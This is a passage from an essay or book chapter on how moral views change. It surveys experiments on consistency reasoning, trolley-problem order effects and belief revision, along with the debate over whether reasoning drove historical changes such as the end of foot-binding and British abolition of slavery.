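
Marius's question led his mother to extend her concern to a stranger, but she might instead have concluded that the family in Oslo would have to hand over Marius too, much as she loved him. As with Mei's judgements about pigs and dogs, the outcome depends partly on how sure she is of each judgement. Suppose the mother is at first 60 per cent sure that handing Jan over is right, 95 per cent sure that handing Marius over would be wrong, and 80 per cent sure that no relevant difference separates them. She has never considered the three claims together, and treats them as independent. Marius's question makes her see that if there is no relevant difference, the right answer must be the same for both. She rules out the combinations that break this rule and scales up the probabilities of the rest. A second, sterner mother starts out 95 per cent sure that handing Jan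 over is right and 60 per cent sure that handing Marius over would be wrong.

| Claim | Mother, before | Mother, after | Sterner mother, before | Sterner mother, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handing Jan over is right | 60% | 27% | 95% | 94% |
| Handing Marius over would be wrong | 95% | 94% | 60% | 27% |
| No relevant difference separates them | 80% | 62% | 80% | 62% |

The same comparison leads one mother to protect both young men and the other to give up both. Each also becomes less sure that the cases are alike, so each has reason to keep looking for a difference.

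Such changes can cancel out in a group's average, so researchers need to record each person's two judgements and how firmly she held them.

### Principles and reflective equilibrium

People can also reach a verdict on a particular case by applying a general principle, such as "it is wrong to cause pain without a good reason". Marius's mother didn't need a principle because she compared one case with another. She might not have been able to state a principle that covered both.

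Moral reasoning involves more than applying principles, because people also use cases to judge principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we may reject a moral theory because we cannot accept what it implies about particular cases. In the philosopher John Rawls's method, a person goes back and forth between her principles, her judgements about cases and her other beliefs, revising each until they all agree, a state called *reflective equilibrium*. Consistency reasoning can help by resolving conflicts between judgements about cases, but it can stop there without arriving at a general principle.

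Cushman and Greene (2011) suggest that ordinary people also approach reflective equilibrium, through a tug-of-war between their intuitions and the principles they are committed to. But Fanselow, in a dissertation on moral intuitions, objects that when an intuition and a principle conflict, the method requires us to revise one of them but doesn't specify which. Consistency reasoning has the same gap.

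Philosophers have proposed default rules for deciding which view to keep. When a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case, *generalists* would normally keep the principle and *particularists* the judgement. Lerner (2013) argues against generalism because people readily endorse false generalisations, such as "all ducks lay eggs", even though drakes don't. Someone may likewise be sure that lying is always wrong only because she was thinking of typical lies. This is a reason to be cautious about sweeping principles, but judgements about cases can be unreliable too, as the experiments with runaway trains show.

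### Runaway trains in a different order

In the *Switch* case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the *Push* case, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into its path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar and reject pushing the man. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented such cases in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad.

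People who saw Push first rated Switch about half a point worse, on average, than people who saw Switch first. They were also more likely to give the two acts the same rating (Schwitzgebel, 2011).

| Group | Rated both alike, Switch first | Rated both alike, Push first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a specialism in ethics | 50% | 75% |

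The effect runs mostly one way. According to Schwitzgebel (2012), people who have condemned pushing tend to condemn diverting as well, but people who have accepted diverting don't go on to accept pushing. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues more generally that only judgements of normally acceptable acts shift, and only straight after an act that people found unacceptable. Consistency reasoning would explain this if people are surer that pushing is wrong than that diverting is right.

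Even if they are reasoning, though, many would reach a different conclusion if they saw the same two cases in another order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked participants about the *doctrine of double effect*, the view that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. The doctrine would justify treating the two cases differently. Among philosophers, 62 per cent of those who saw Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of scenarios to influence people in the same direction, the difference was larger, at 70 per cent compared with 28 per cent.

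Many of these philosophers seem to have chosen a principle to fit verdicts that depended partly on the order in which they happened to see the cases. Each could have reached a small reflective equilibrium, with cases and principle in agreement, and still disagreed with a colleague who saw the same cases in another order. Their expertise did not prevent this. In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, the effects were no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion on the issues.

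### Facing both cases at once

Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017) made the conflict easier to notice in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*. They randomly divided 300 people recruited online into three groups. One group could divert a boxcar so that it killed one worker instead of three. Another could open a trapdoor to drop a large man in front of a boxcar, killing him but saving five. The third group faced both emergencies at once and had time to use only one of the two switches.

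| Choice | Diverting case alone | Dropping case alone | Both at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divert (one dies, three live) | 75.5% | – | 18.1% |
| Drop (one dies, five live) | – | 41% | 45% |
| Do nothing | 24.5% | 59% | 37.2% |

Dropping the man fits the principle of saving the most lives, and doing nothing fits a ban on harmful acts. Diverting fits only the view that harm is more acceptable as a side effect than as a means, and people rarely state this view when researchers ask for their reasons. Support for diverting fell sharply once people had to compare the cases.

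The collapse exaggerates how many people changed their minds, because the third group had an extra option. If nobody's verdicts had changed, everyone willing to drop the man was also willing to divert the boxcar, and those people preferred dropping him to save five over diverting to save three, then 41 per cent would have dropped the man, 34.5 per cent would have diverted the boxcar, and 24.5 per cent would have done nothing. In the experiment, the share who diverted was about 16 points lower than this, while the share who did nothing was about 13 points higher and the share who dropped the man about 4 points higher. On these assumptions, the comparison made more people unwilling to harm anyone than willing to sacrifice someone for the greater number. But the rise in doing nothing was only borderline statistically significant, and some people may have chosen it because they found the decision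 too hard.

### A counterexample to a principle

People can also revise their principles. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) used the principle that in matters of life and death one should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives. Most people agree with this principle, yet almost everyone thinks it is wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use his organs to save five others.

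In the first experiment, 195 people online judged a series of stories. For a random half of the participants, the last story was the transplant case. Everyone then rated several statements, including the principle, on a sliding scale with no numbers, to make their answers hard to remember. About six hours later, 67 of the participants rated the principle again. Those who had read the transplant case agreed with the principle less than the others did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay.

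In a second experiment, which 117 people completed, some participants rated the principle only after the delay. There was a 67 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person who had not read the transplant case would favour the principle more than a randomly chosen person who had. A 50 per cent chance would mean no effect. Horne and colleagues infer that people revise such beliefs without being prompted.

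This is better evidence of value-inference than the order effects, because the researchers gave people no new facts about the real world and set one of their existing judgements against a principle most people accept. However, participants did not rate the principle before reading the stories, so the experiments compare groups rather than track individual changes of mind. Some people may also have realised only afterwards that "whatever is necessary" includes killing an innocent patient. They would then have understood the principle better without giving up any belief. Two thirds of the participants did not return, although their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who returned.

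### Arguments about real questions

Most arguments don't reveal such an obvious conflict in people's views. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (2018), Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma, then gave them reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both. People reversed their choice somewhat more often after reading opposing reasons than supporting ones, but they were more likely to keep it than change it whichever reasons they read. In another study, on political positions, Stanley found that many people who kept their position after considering reasons on both sides became more confident in it.

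Even when people's moral judgements change, reasons may not explain the change. Rehren (2020) compared people's moral judgements at different times and found that when the judgements changed, it was seldom clearly because people had changed their minds in response to reasons. A reversed answer may be only noise, as with the kidney choices that Keswani and colleagues studied.

A longer course of study may do more. Oktar (2023) compared the views of students on an introductory moral philosophy course with those of students on other courses, on questions such as abortion and eating meat. The philosophy course changed students' views, apparently by making them rely less on intuition. Students who trust their gut reactions less may accept arguments they would once have resisted, but the result doesn't show that they had noticed a contradiction.

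The best evidence on behaviour comes from Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), who randomly assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read an article, discussed the topic in class and could watch a video. The researchers then examined what 495 of the students bought on campus. The share of meals containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. In a survey, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The same researchers reported a replication in 2023.

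A drop of about one meat meal in seven is a sizable effect for one article and one discussion. But Kumar and May explain in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* that the article's argument rested on a principle against causing pain without good reason, so the study tests reasoning from a principle, not the comparison of cases. A student could also have learned from the article how farms treat animals, as Ruth did, or ordered a salad because her classmates did. Measuring how much the reasoning contributed would require a third group that learned the same facts without hearing the argument.

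### Contradictions in people's own rankings

Milton Rokeach's experiments at Michigan State University in the late 1960s are unusual because he followed people for more than a year. Students ranked eighteen values in order of importance. Rokeach then showed one group that earlier students had ranked freedom first and equality eleventh. He suggested that the earlier students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's, and invited the group to compare their own rankings with those. He also showed them that people who supported civil rights demonstrations tended to rank equality higher. A control group only ranked the values.

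More than a year later, the students in the first group ranked equality higher than they had at the start, while the control group's ranking had changed little. Their behaviour also changed. Some months after the session, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, invited the students by letter to join, and more than twice as many responded from the first group as from the control group.

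If the students already believed that everyone's freedom mattered, and realised that their rankings did not reflect this, they were drawing an inference, not re-weighting their values. But ranking freedom above equality is not contradictory. Rokeach himself thought people changed because they were dissatisfied with what the comparison revealed about them. The students had also learned what their fellow students thought, and his remark about selfishness hinted at the answer he preferred. His experiments show that a short confrontation can have lasting effects, but not whether the contradiction or the embarrassment caused them.

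### Why small effects may not add up

In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) examine whether evidence of this kind supports the view that reasoning is a powerful cause of moral change. They question the claim that reasoning directly changes many people's minds, which is different from the claim that a few people reason their way to a new view and everyone else copies them. They argue that nobody yet knows whether reasoning has this direct effect, not that it has none.

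Their main example is Campbell and Kumar's theory. They found that its general claim about people changing their opinions through consistency reasoning rested on three papers about order effects, none of which had measured consistency reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the first dilemma makes part of a causal chain stand out, such as the path from the agent's act to the victim's death, and people then notice the same path in the second. They would see the second case differently without having checked whether they were being consistent. Kumar and May think it likely that people are reasoning from one case to the other, and cite the experiment in which people faced both cases at once. The causal-chain explanation fits that experiment less easily, but the researchers didn't ask people why they chose as they did.

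Rehren and Blunden also doubt that we can learn much from trolley dilemmas about how moral views on slavery or gay rights changed. The moral changes that most interest philosophers extended concern or equal standing to people who had lacked it, whereas everyone in a trolley dilemma already counts morally. In a review of research on reasoning and moral judgement, Rehren found that almost 80 per cent of the published studies had used dilemmas about sacrificing someone. Most of the experiments that encouraged or discouraged reflection had no significant effect on people's judgements.

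Another problem is that the effects are small. Half a point is less than a tenth of a seven-point scale, whereas people who came to condemn slavery completely reversed their view. This comparison is a little unfair because half a point is an average, which can hide large individual changes. Half the participants could have moved by one point, or one in six by three. Since the order of the cases raised the share of equal ratings by 15 to 19 percentage points in the three main groups, some participants may well have moved a long way. But nobody has shown that they did, or that they still held the new view a week later.

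Small effects could still build up if people reason often and the changes last. Suppose each comparison moves a person's judgement by half a point. If every shift is permanent, six comparisons move it by three points, which is enough to turn mild approval into clear condemnation. If half of the accumulated shift fades before each new comparison, the total never goes above one point. Rehren and Blunden know of no study that shows how often people reason about moral questions in daily life, or whether the resulting changes usually last.

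The experiments on principles and rankings give a little evidence about whether a change lasts. Horne and colleagues found an effect after six hours and Rokeach after more than a year, though he had given people more than a contradiction to think about. But the students in Bohm's death penalty classes returned to their old views within a few years, so we can't assume that an effect will last. We also don't know how often inconsistencies change moral views. Researchers could measure this by prompting people at random moments over several months to report any moral comparison they had just made or heard, and by asking for their moral verdicts at regular intervals.

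### Reasoning over years and in company

Kumar and May think that pessimists caricature reasoning as someone sitting by themselves, reading an argument and either being convinced or not. They think reasoning is often social, partly unconscious and slow, and they compare moral arguments to avocado trees, which may take years to bear fruit. They agree with Rehren and Blunden that argument alone is not enough to change a society.

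Kumar and May's opening example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, an American congregation known for picketing soldiers' funerals with signs attacking gay people. She spent years debating with strangers on Twitter, some of whom became friends, and left the church in 2012. She says that their kindness made her willing to listen, but that she might never have changed her views without their arguments, which showed her inconsistencies in her beliefs. If most changes of mind take years, hour-long experiments should find small effects. Kumar and May's point therefore makes small effects weaker evidence that reasoning has little influence on moral views, but it isn't evidence that the influence is large.

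In some experiments, people condemn a taboo act that seems harmless, such as siblings kissing, but can't say what is wrong with it. Psychologists have inferred that feelings produce such verdicts and that reasons come afterwards. Kumar and May reply that people may be reasoning unconsciously, responding to a risk of harm that they can't put into words. They cite studies in which people's verdicts on such acts varied with how risky they thought the acts were. They add that the evidence for feelings producing moral verdicts has weakened. Early experiments seemed to show that a foul smell or a bitter drink made moral judgements harsher, but when researchers pooled published and unpublished results, the effect was tiny at best.

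If people can't report their inferences, researchers need other ways to detect them. An unconscious inference should still spread to similar cases and respond to relevant differences. Suppose a woman comes to oppose factory farming for no reason she can name. If she also comes to oppose keeping mink in small cages, but not keeping mussels on ropes, her verdicts follow a pattern that researchers could check. Without such checks, they couldn't tell slow unconscious inference from a gradual change in what she cares about.

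The social side of reasoning is the hardest to assess, because a friend who points out a contradiction may also supply new facts, affection and the prospect of approval. Kumar and May suggest that conversation improves reasoning even between people who are each defending their own side, provided they can recognise a good argument. But some of their evidence concerns what they call *social proof*, or treating other people's behaviour as evidence. In one study at a Stanford café, customers ordered slightly more meatless meals after reading that 30 per cent of Americans were starting to eat less meat. These customers may have been reasoning from a new belief about other people, in which case any change in their verdict would be model-updating.

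Phelps-Roper's account can't show whether the arguments or the friendships mattered more, since she had both. A fair test would pair volunteers with equally friendly partners for a year of regular conversations about the same subject. All the partners would mention the same facts, but only half of them, chosen at random, would compare the subject with cases the volunteer already condemned. If the volunteers who heard these comparisons changed their verdicts more often than the others, and changed back when someone offered a relevant difference between the cases that they could accept, the comparisons would explain the additional changes.

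## What it takes to explain a historical change

Nobody can run such a trial on a change that is already over, so historians and philosophers depend on surviving records to explain why a whole society turned against a practice. They usually start by linking the change to something else that grew at about the same time, such as knowledge of the victims' suffering or the amount of public argument. They then propose a mental process, such as consistency reasoning, to explain the link.

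In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden set out four things that an explanation of a historical change in moral values has to establish. They had reasoning in mind, but the same requirements apply to re-weighting, for example when a secure childhood is the supposed cause.

1. The supposed cause and the moral change went together in the same individuals.
2. The cause came first.
3. No *confounder*, meaning a common cause of both, explains why they went together.
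4. The proposed mental process is what connects them.

### Who learned and who changed

Suppose two towns in Clara's country each have 100 adults, all of whom approve of forced labour and know little about it. Ten years after the inspector publishes his report, 50 adults in each town believe it and 50 condemn forced labour.

| | Eastham | Westham |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Believe the report and condemn forced labour | 34 | 25 |
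| Believe the report but still approve | 16 | 25 |
| Condemn forced labour without believing the report | 16 | 25 |
| Neither | 34 | 25 |

A historian who had only the totals could not tell the towns apart. In Eastham, 68 per cent of the people who believe the report condemn forced labour, compared with 32 per cent of the others. In Westham, the figure is 50 per cent for both groups. In a third town with the same totals, the 50 who believe the report and the 50 who condemn forced labour might not overlap at all, so that no one who turned against forced labour believed the report.

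Reasoning happens in individual minds, so someone who thinks that people reasoned from the report to a new verdict needs to show the pattern in Eastham. Historians often lack even the totals. Rehren and Blunden point out that Kumar and Campbell's case histories mainly show that people gained *access* to relevant facts, not that they believed them. The internet has given people far more access to scientific information over three decades, but average scientific knowledge has barely changed. Similarly, a pamphlet's print run shows roughly how many people could have read it, but not how many did or what they thought of it.

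### Which came first, and what else was changing

People who have contact with members of another group tend to be less prejudiced against them, and Kumar and Campbell treat such contact as a major source of the facts people reason from. But people who have already become less prejudiced may also seek contact. Similarly, speeches against a practice may multiply because speakers want to join a cause that is already winning. To rule this out, a historian would need dated evidence of what the audiences thought before the speeches began.

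Even when the proposed cause came before the change, a confounder may explain both. In Rehren and Blunden's example, a researcher finds more lung cancer among people who carry their phones in a breast pocket. Many of these people smoke, and their other pockets are full of cigarettes and lighters. Smoking may therefore explain both where they keep their phones and why they fall ill.

Something similar could explain the pattern in Eastham. Suppose 50 of its 100 adults went to school. Of these, 40 believe the report and 10 do not, and 32 of the believers and 8 of the non-believers condemn forced labour. Of the 50 who did not go to school, 10 believe the report and 40 do not, and 2 of the believers and 8 of the non-believers condemn forced labour. So 80 per cent of the schooled and 20 per cent of the unschooled condemn it, whether or not they believe the report. Schooling would then account for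 the whole difference between believers and non-believers.

Personality, religion, age and pressure to conform are other possible confounders. Prosperity is an especially difficult one because it may make people more interested in learning about others and also freer to care about them. If it does both, knowledge would rise alongside concern, so re-weighting could look like model-updating.

### What connects the facts to the verdict

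Even if historians could show that new facts caused a moral change, they would still need to find out how the facts caused it. Reading about beaten labourers may lead someone to compare them with people she already protects, or it may simply make her feel pity, guilt or outrage. In research on contact between groups, reduced anxiety and increased empathy seem to explain more of the fall in prejudice than greater knowledge does. A change by either route, comparison or emotion, could be model-updating if the weights she gives her values stay the same. If her pity leaves her caring more about welfare in general, she has also re-weighted her values.

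Statisticians can test a proposed link of this kind if someone measured it at the time, but nobody surveyed eighteenth-century readers about the comparisons they were drawing. Kumar and Campbell therefore argue that consistency reasoning is the best explanation of the link between facts and moral change. Rehren and Blunden reply that all moral reasoning relies on factual beliefs, so the link isn't evidence for one kind of reasoning over another.

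The relevant belief may also be about the institution rather than its victims. Several philosophers think that some moral progress depends on people no longer seeing their institutions as natural, necessary and inevitable, an idea that *It's Only Natural! Moral Progress Through Denaturalization* (2025) develops. If Clara's neighbours condemn forced labour because they no longer believe the harvest would fail without it, they have changed their minds by model-updating. A historian who looked only at what they had learned about the labourers would miss the cause.

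### Old arguments and sudden endings

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah raises an objection about timing in *The Honor Code* (2010), which examines the end of duelling, foot-binding in China and Atlantic slavery. Kumar and May quote him as saying that the moral case against each practice was "well known and clearly made" while people still followed it. If people had known the arguments for generations, hearing them can't explain why the practice collapsed when it did.

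Appiah explains moral revolutions by appealing to honour. He told the online magazine Big Think that honour is an entitlement to respect under some code, and that people with a sense of honour care whether they are entitled to that respect. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *In Defence of Honour*, he explains that duellists felt a demand they could not resist, even though it conflicted with everything else they thought right. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, 2022) summarises his theory as the claim that a moral revolution happens when a group reinterprets what its members must do to deserve respect.

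Foot-binding is Appiah's most striking case. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's *Review of THE HONOR CODE* describes how foreigners were sending pictures of women's tiny feet around the world when China had recently lost wars to Japan and Britain. Campaigners used the wish to restore national honour to persuade high-ranking families to pledge not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Big Think's *How to Change Society* repeats the political scientist Gerry Mackie's example of a large group of families in the countryside south of Beijing, where 99 per cent of women born before 1890 had bound feet and none born after 1919 did.

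The double pledge suggests one reason foot-binding had lasted so long. A family that thought binding cruel might still bind a daughter's feet if respectable families would not otherwise accept her as a bride. The pledge supplied husbands for girls with unbound feet, so it made stopping easier even for parents whose moral view of binding had not changed. Foot-binding may therefore have continued after people privately stopped approving of it, as genital cutting has in many of the countries Bicchieri discusses. If so, we can learn little from the date it ended about when people came to think it wrong.

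Honour can end a practice in different ways, and is not a fourth process alongside the other three. A mandarin who discovers that foreigners despise a custom has learned a fact, and one who comes to care more about China's standing has re-weighted his values. A duellist who always thought duelling wrong, and gives it up when his friends start to laugh at it, has changed his conduct but not his moral judgement. Anyone who says honour ended a practice still has to find out which of these happened.

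### Could the arguments have been working slowly?

Kumar and May reply that Appiah expects arguments to work too fast. They say people may take decades to absorb an argument, so the delay he treats as evidence that the argument failed may have been the time it needed to work. They add that reasoning includes looking for workable alternatives. For instance, the moral case against factory farming is already familiar, but good plant-based food removes a common objection to acting on it.

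The reply is plausible, but a delay of unspecified length fits almost any date. To test it against Appiah's view, historians need evidence of what people privately thought during the delay, from diaries, letters or court testimony. If arguments were working slowly, private disapproval should have risen well before the practice declined, and first among people who had heard the arguments. If honour changed people's verdicts, disapproval should have stayed low until the practice became embarrassing, then risen quickly among everyone who cared about that embarrassment, including people who had never heard the arguments. If disapproval was already high and stayed level for decades, something had changed people's verdicts earlier, and honour or pledges would explain only why they finally acted.

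Comparing places would help too. Suppose some provinces had a long public debate about a practice, some had a campaign about national honour, some had both and some had neither. If the practice ended only in provinces with both, asking which one caused the change would be a mistake, like asking whether the length or the width of the farmer's field produced its new corner. Appiah's own advice to reformers combines argument and honour. In Big Think's *Can Individuals Spark a Moral Revolution?*, he recommends stating the arguments clearly, connecting them with dishonour and organising groups committed to the new norm.

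Such comparisons need failures as well as successes. Klenk and colleagues suspect selection bias in this field, because philosophers have mostly studied revolutions they approve of. We can't tell from successful reforms alone how often the same arguments or appeals to honour failed. In a magazine article quoted in *How does repugnance change over time?* (2010), Appiah did make one useful comparison, between the campaign against foot-binding in China and the less successful one against genital cutting in Africa. He says the Chinese campaign succeeded partly because it "created institutions" and did not rely on rhetoric. But the two campaigns also differed in country, century and custom, so this comparison alone can't show that the institutions caused the difference in outcome.

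### Many reasoners or a few

Reasoning can change a society directly or indirectly. It is a *direct* cause when enough people reason their way to a new verdict to shift the society as a whole. It is an *indirect* cause when a few people reason their way to the new verdict, and prestige, law, rhetoric or conformity then spreads it to everyone else. Kumar and Campbell defend the direct version and exclude the influence of prestigious people from their model.

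Suppose five people in a town reason their way to condemning forced labour, and 45 others follow because they admire the five. Direct reasoning accounts for only a tenth of the changes, but without it none of the 50 would have happened. Rehren and Blunden suggest that calling reasoning an important cause of moral change must at least mean that change would slow noticeably without it. The five people's reasoning passes this test, although it caused most of the changes indirectly. We therefore can't tell how much of a change depended on reasoning just by counting the people who reasoned.

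Indirect spread can also make the table of towns misleading. Some of the 25 people in Westham who condemned forced labour without believing the report may have copied neighbours who did believe it. In that case the report helped change people's verdicts, even though belief and verdict were unrelated across the town. A historian could check whether these people changed later than the believers, and whether they knew any believers.

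Kumar and May describe experimental evidence that prestige can spread a norm. In a study at an American high school, researchers identified the most popular students and trained a randomly chosen group of them to speak out against harassment. By the end of the year, students with closer ties to this group were more inclined to find harassment unacceptable, and teachers were less likely to have disciplined them for conflicts with other students. Kumar and May accept that it is often unclear whether people in such cases merely conform or treat others' behaviour as evidence.

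In *Another Brick in the Wall?* (2024), Rehren and Sauer also see good reasons to think that social learning shapes episodes of moral progress. However, as a post on Econlib points out, conformity can explain any one person's belief but not why a whole society's attitudes change. People who conform adopt a view that somebody else held first, and that person may have reached it through a new fact, a new weighting of values or an inference.

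Direct and indirect reasoning should also have different observable effects. Kumar and Campbell expect progress to last longer when people appreciate the reasons for it. If they are right, people who only followed a leader should be quicker to abandon the new view when the leader recants or falls from favour, and worse at applying it to cases the leader never mentioned.

### How much a historical case can show

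Rehren and Blunden conclude that, for now, no one can show from historical evidence that moral reasoning directly causes moral progress. Showing this would require repeated measurements of moral beliefs, reasoning and possible confounders, preferably in the same people, and they know of no historical case with such data. They defend this standard against the complaint that it is too high by arguing that philosophers use theories of moral progress to advise campaigners, and that ambitious claims about whole societies should be hard to establish.

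They are right about the strong claim. But they also say that the evidence so far should not change anyone's estimate at all, and that is too strict as a general rule. Suppose someone thinks it 50 per cent likely that the inspector's report changed verdicts across the country. If it did, belief in the report and condemnation of forced labour would certainly have risen together. If it didn't, there is still a 75 per cent chance that schooling or prosperity would have made both rise. When she learns that both rose, she should become 57 per cent confident. The increase is small because schooling or prosperity would probably have produced the same pattern anyway, and there would be no increase if they were certain to produce it.

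Historical cases can also support some firmer conclusions. They can rule out an explanation that gets the dates wrong. This is the sound part of Appiah's objection. An argument that was familiar for a century can't by itself explain why a practice ended in a particular decade, even if the practice would not have ended without the argument. Records of who had access to a text can set an upper limit on how many people changed their minds by reading it. If only 30 of a town's 100 adults could have seen the report, at least 20 of the 50 who turned against forced labour did so in some other way. A diary or memoir can be good evidence that a process occurred in one person, but not of how common it was.

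Claims about indirect reasoning are often easier to investigate than claims about direct reasoning, because leaders leave more records than their followers do. Historians may be able to establish what Kang Youwei, a leading campaigner against foot-binding, had read before he turned against the practice, and which organisations he then helped to build. It is harder to establish whether his followers would have changed without him. For ordinary people, the best substitutes for a survey are dated records of what they did, such as the petitions and votes in the British campaign against slavery. These show what people publicly supported, but not how they came to support it.

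## Which process ended British slavery

The British campaign against slavery left better records than almost any other moral change of its time. Parliament's journals list more than 12,000 petitions. Subscription lists, newspapers, the names of some MPs who voted with the abolitionists and one long roll of signatures from Manchester also survive. These records bear on why so many Britons came to condemn slavery and why Parliament ended it, which people often treat as one question. Historians and economists have better evidence about why Parliament acted, but that evidence doesn't settle why so many Britons came to condemn slavery.

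### From the Quakers to 1838

*Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) describes how much Britain had at stake. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried more than half of the enslaved people who crossed the Atlantic, and in 1805 Britain's West Indian colonies produced more than half of the world's sugar. The Quakers, a small Protestant denomination, were the first to organise against the slave trade. By the mid-1770s they were expelling members who took part in it, and in 1783 they unsuccessfully petitioned Parliament. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society to abolish the trade. The next year, 11,000 people in Manchester, a fifth of the town, signed a petition against it.

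Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 but not slavery itself. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown says in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that abolitionists expected slavery to decline steadily once the trade ended. When it didn't, they began campaigning in 1823 for better treatment of slaves. In 1830, after the planters failed to cooperate, the abolitionists began campaigning for emancipation. A large revolt broke out in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and the Reform Act of 1832 gave seats in Parliament to new industrial towns.

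The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 formally ended slavery on 1 August 1834. It gave slave owners £20 million, about 5 per cent of Britain's GDP, and turned most slaves into "apprentices". *Damon’s Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* reports that former field workers had to work forty and a half hours a week without pay. Many abolitionists protested, according to the Voluntary Action History Society's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013), and full freedom came in 1838.

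### What people learned about the trade

The abolitionists began by collecting facts. Thomas Clarkson, their chief investigator, travelled to Bristol, Liverpool and other ports, interviewed sailors, and brought back shackles and thumbscrews. His colleagues printed a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into the hold. Clarkson wrote that the diagram made "an instantaneous impression of horror upon all who saw it". Two former slaves living in England, Ottobah Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano, published books against slavery in 1787 and 1789. In *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade*, the clergyman John Newton described what he had seen and done as a slave trader.

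Defenders of the trade also made factual claims, which the MP William Wilberforce answered in 1807 in *A Letter on the Abolition of the Slave Trade*. They said that slaves in Africa lived in extreme misery anyway, and that Africans would massacre captives they could no longer sell. Their "grand Objection", as Wilberforce called it, was that the number of slaves in the West Indies would dwindle without new imports. He replied that poor food, poor clothing and overwork were enough to explain the decline. If the two sides had disagreed only about values, they would have had little reason to argue about how well slaves were fed. But some defenders may have believed these claims because they already supported the trade.

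Defenders also claimed that slaves were unfit for freedom. An introduction to Clarkson's history of the campaign, *The History of the Rise*, calls this argument "more plausible than sound", but many abolitionists partly accepted it. The Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters* notes that Wilberforce thought in 1807 that the slaves were not yet ready. *Those who wish to see the slave system decline*, a study of abolitionists at Cambridge, describes a plan to free slaves only at a certain age or after they had learned to live as paid labourers. People who believed this could condemn slavery and still oppose ending it immediately.

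The main objection to explaining abolition by new facts is that the people closest to slavery already knew them. John Newton is the best-known example. According to Rouse's *John Newton (1725–1807)*, he left the slave trade more than thirty years before the abolition committee formed, and wrote openly about his part in it in 1764. He condemned it publicly only in the 1780s, and no report about slave ships could have told him much. But he may have turned against the trade long before then. The Cowper and Newton Museum's *A lecture by Professor John Coffey* discusses an anonymous eyewitness account in an antislavery pamphlet of 1762. If Newton wrote it, he lacked the will to condemn the trade under his own name for twenty years.

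The objection is much weaker for the people who signed petitions, since most of them had never seen a slave ship. Brown says the campaign worked by "making visible what everybody knew but didn't want to think about". That could describe either model-updating or value-inference. Some people may have learned from the *Brookes* print how badly slaves suffered, as Clara did from the inspector's report. Others may have already known, and the picture may have forced them to draw a conclusion they had avoided. Nobody recorded what people believed before they saw the print, so we can't tell how many people were in each group.

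One factual premise used to defend slavery did lose credibility in the decades before abolition. Europeans had long justified slavery by saying that slaves were captives from a just war, whose captors had spared their lives. Brown says that people came to see this as a convenient fiction in the mid-eighteenth century. Anyone who had sincerely believed it and then learned how traders really obtained slaves had a new reason to condemn the trade, even if their values hadn't changed.

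### Liberty, scripture and the golden rule

Most antislavery arguments started from values the audience already held. The potter Josiah Wedgwood's firm designed the movement's emblem, a kneeling slave who asks "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?". Figueroa and Fouka quote a Quaker letter, printed in several newspapers in April 1833, that starts from the commandment to love one's neighbour. According to the letter, neighbours include people of every nation and colour, so buying and selling them breaks the commandment. A poem in the *Derby Mercury* ten years earlier had described slavery as a stain on Britain's name as "a nation of freemen".

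A Christian reader who accepted the commandment could resist the conclusion only by finding a relevant difference between Africans and the people he already recognised as neighbours. Many defenders of slavery cited race as that difference. According to Brown, almost all European abolitionists also believed in racial inferiority to some degree, but did not think it justified slavery. They argued for freedom but not equality, and expected freed people to go on working much as before.

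The Quakers are the clearest case of value-inference. They had owned slaves since they first arrived in the Americas. But they also opposed violence and were uneasy about wealth, and Brown points out that slavery depended on regular violence and produced enormous wealth. Quaker reformers therefore argued that slaveholding was un-Quaker, and they got a hearing because the Quakers had no fixed creed or strong hierarchy to silence them. The Quakers then expelled members who would not comply, which suggests they took the conclusion seriously. Brown adds that they wanted to reinforce their distinct identity, so the inference was probably not their only motive.

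Elsewhere, people noticed inconsistencies for years without resolving them. In the 1770s, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. Brown takes this as a sign that both sides thought slavery wrong, yet little changed in the short term. The French philosopher Condorcet thought women and slaves were both denied their natural rights. He wanted women to have theirs immediately but slaves to wait decades, because he feared that freeing them sooner could collapse the economy and ruin their owners.

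The golden rule is also far older than abolition. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast's introduction to an interview with Brown, people questioned slavery in many civilisations, but only the British movement of the eighteenth century grew into a lasting and successful campaign. If widely shared values and a little reasoning had been enough, other societies would probably have produced similar movements. Inference doesn't explain why so many people started listening to the arguments in the late 1780s, though it can explain why the arguments convinced them once they did.

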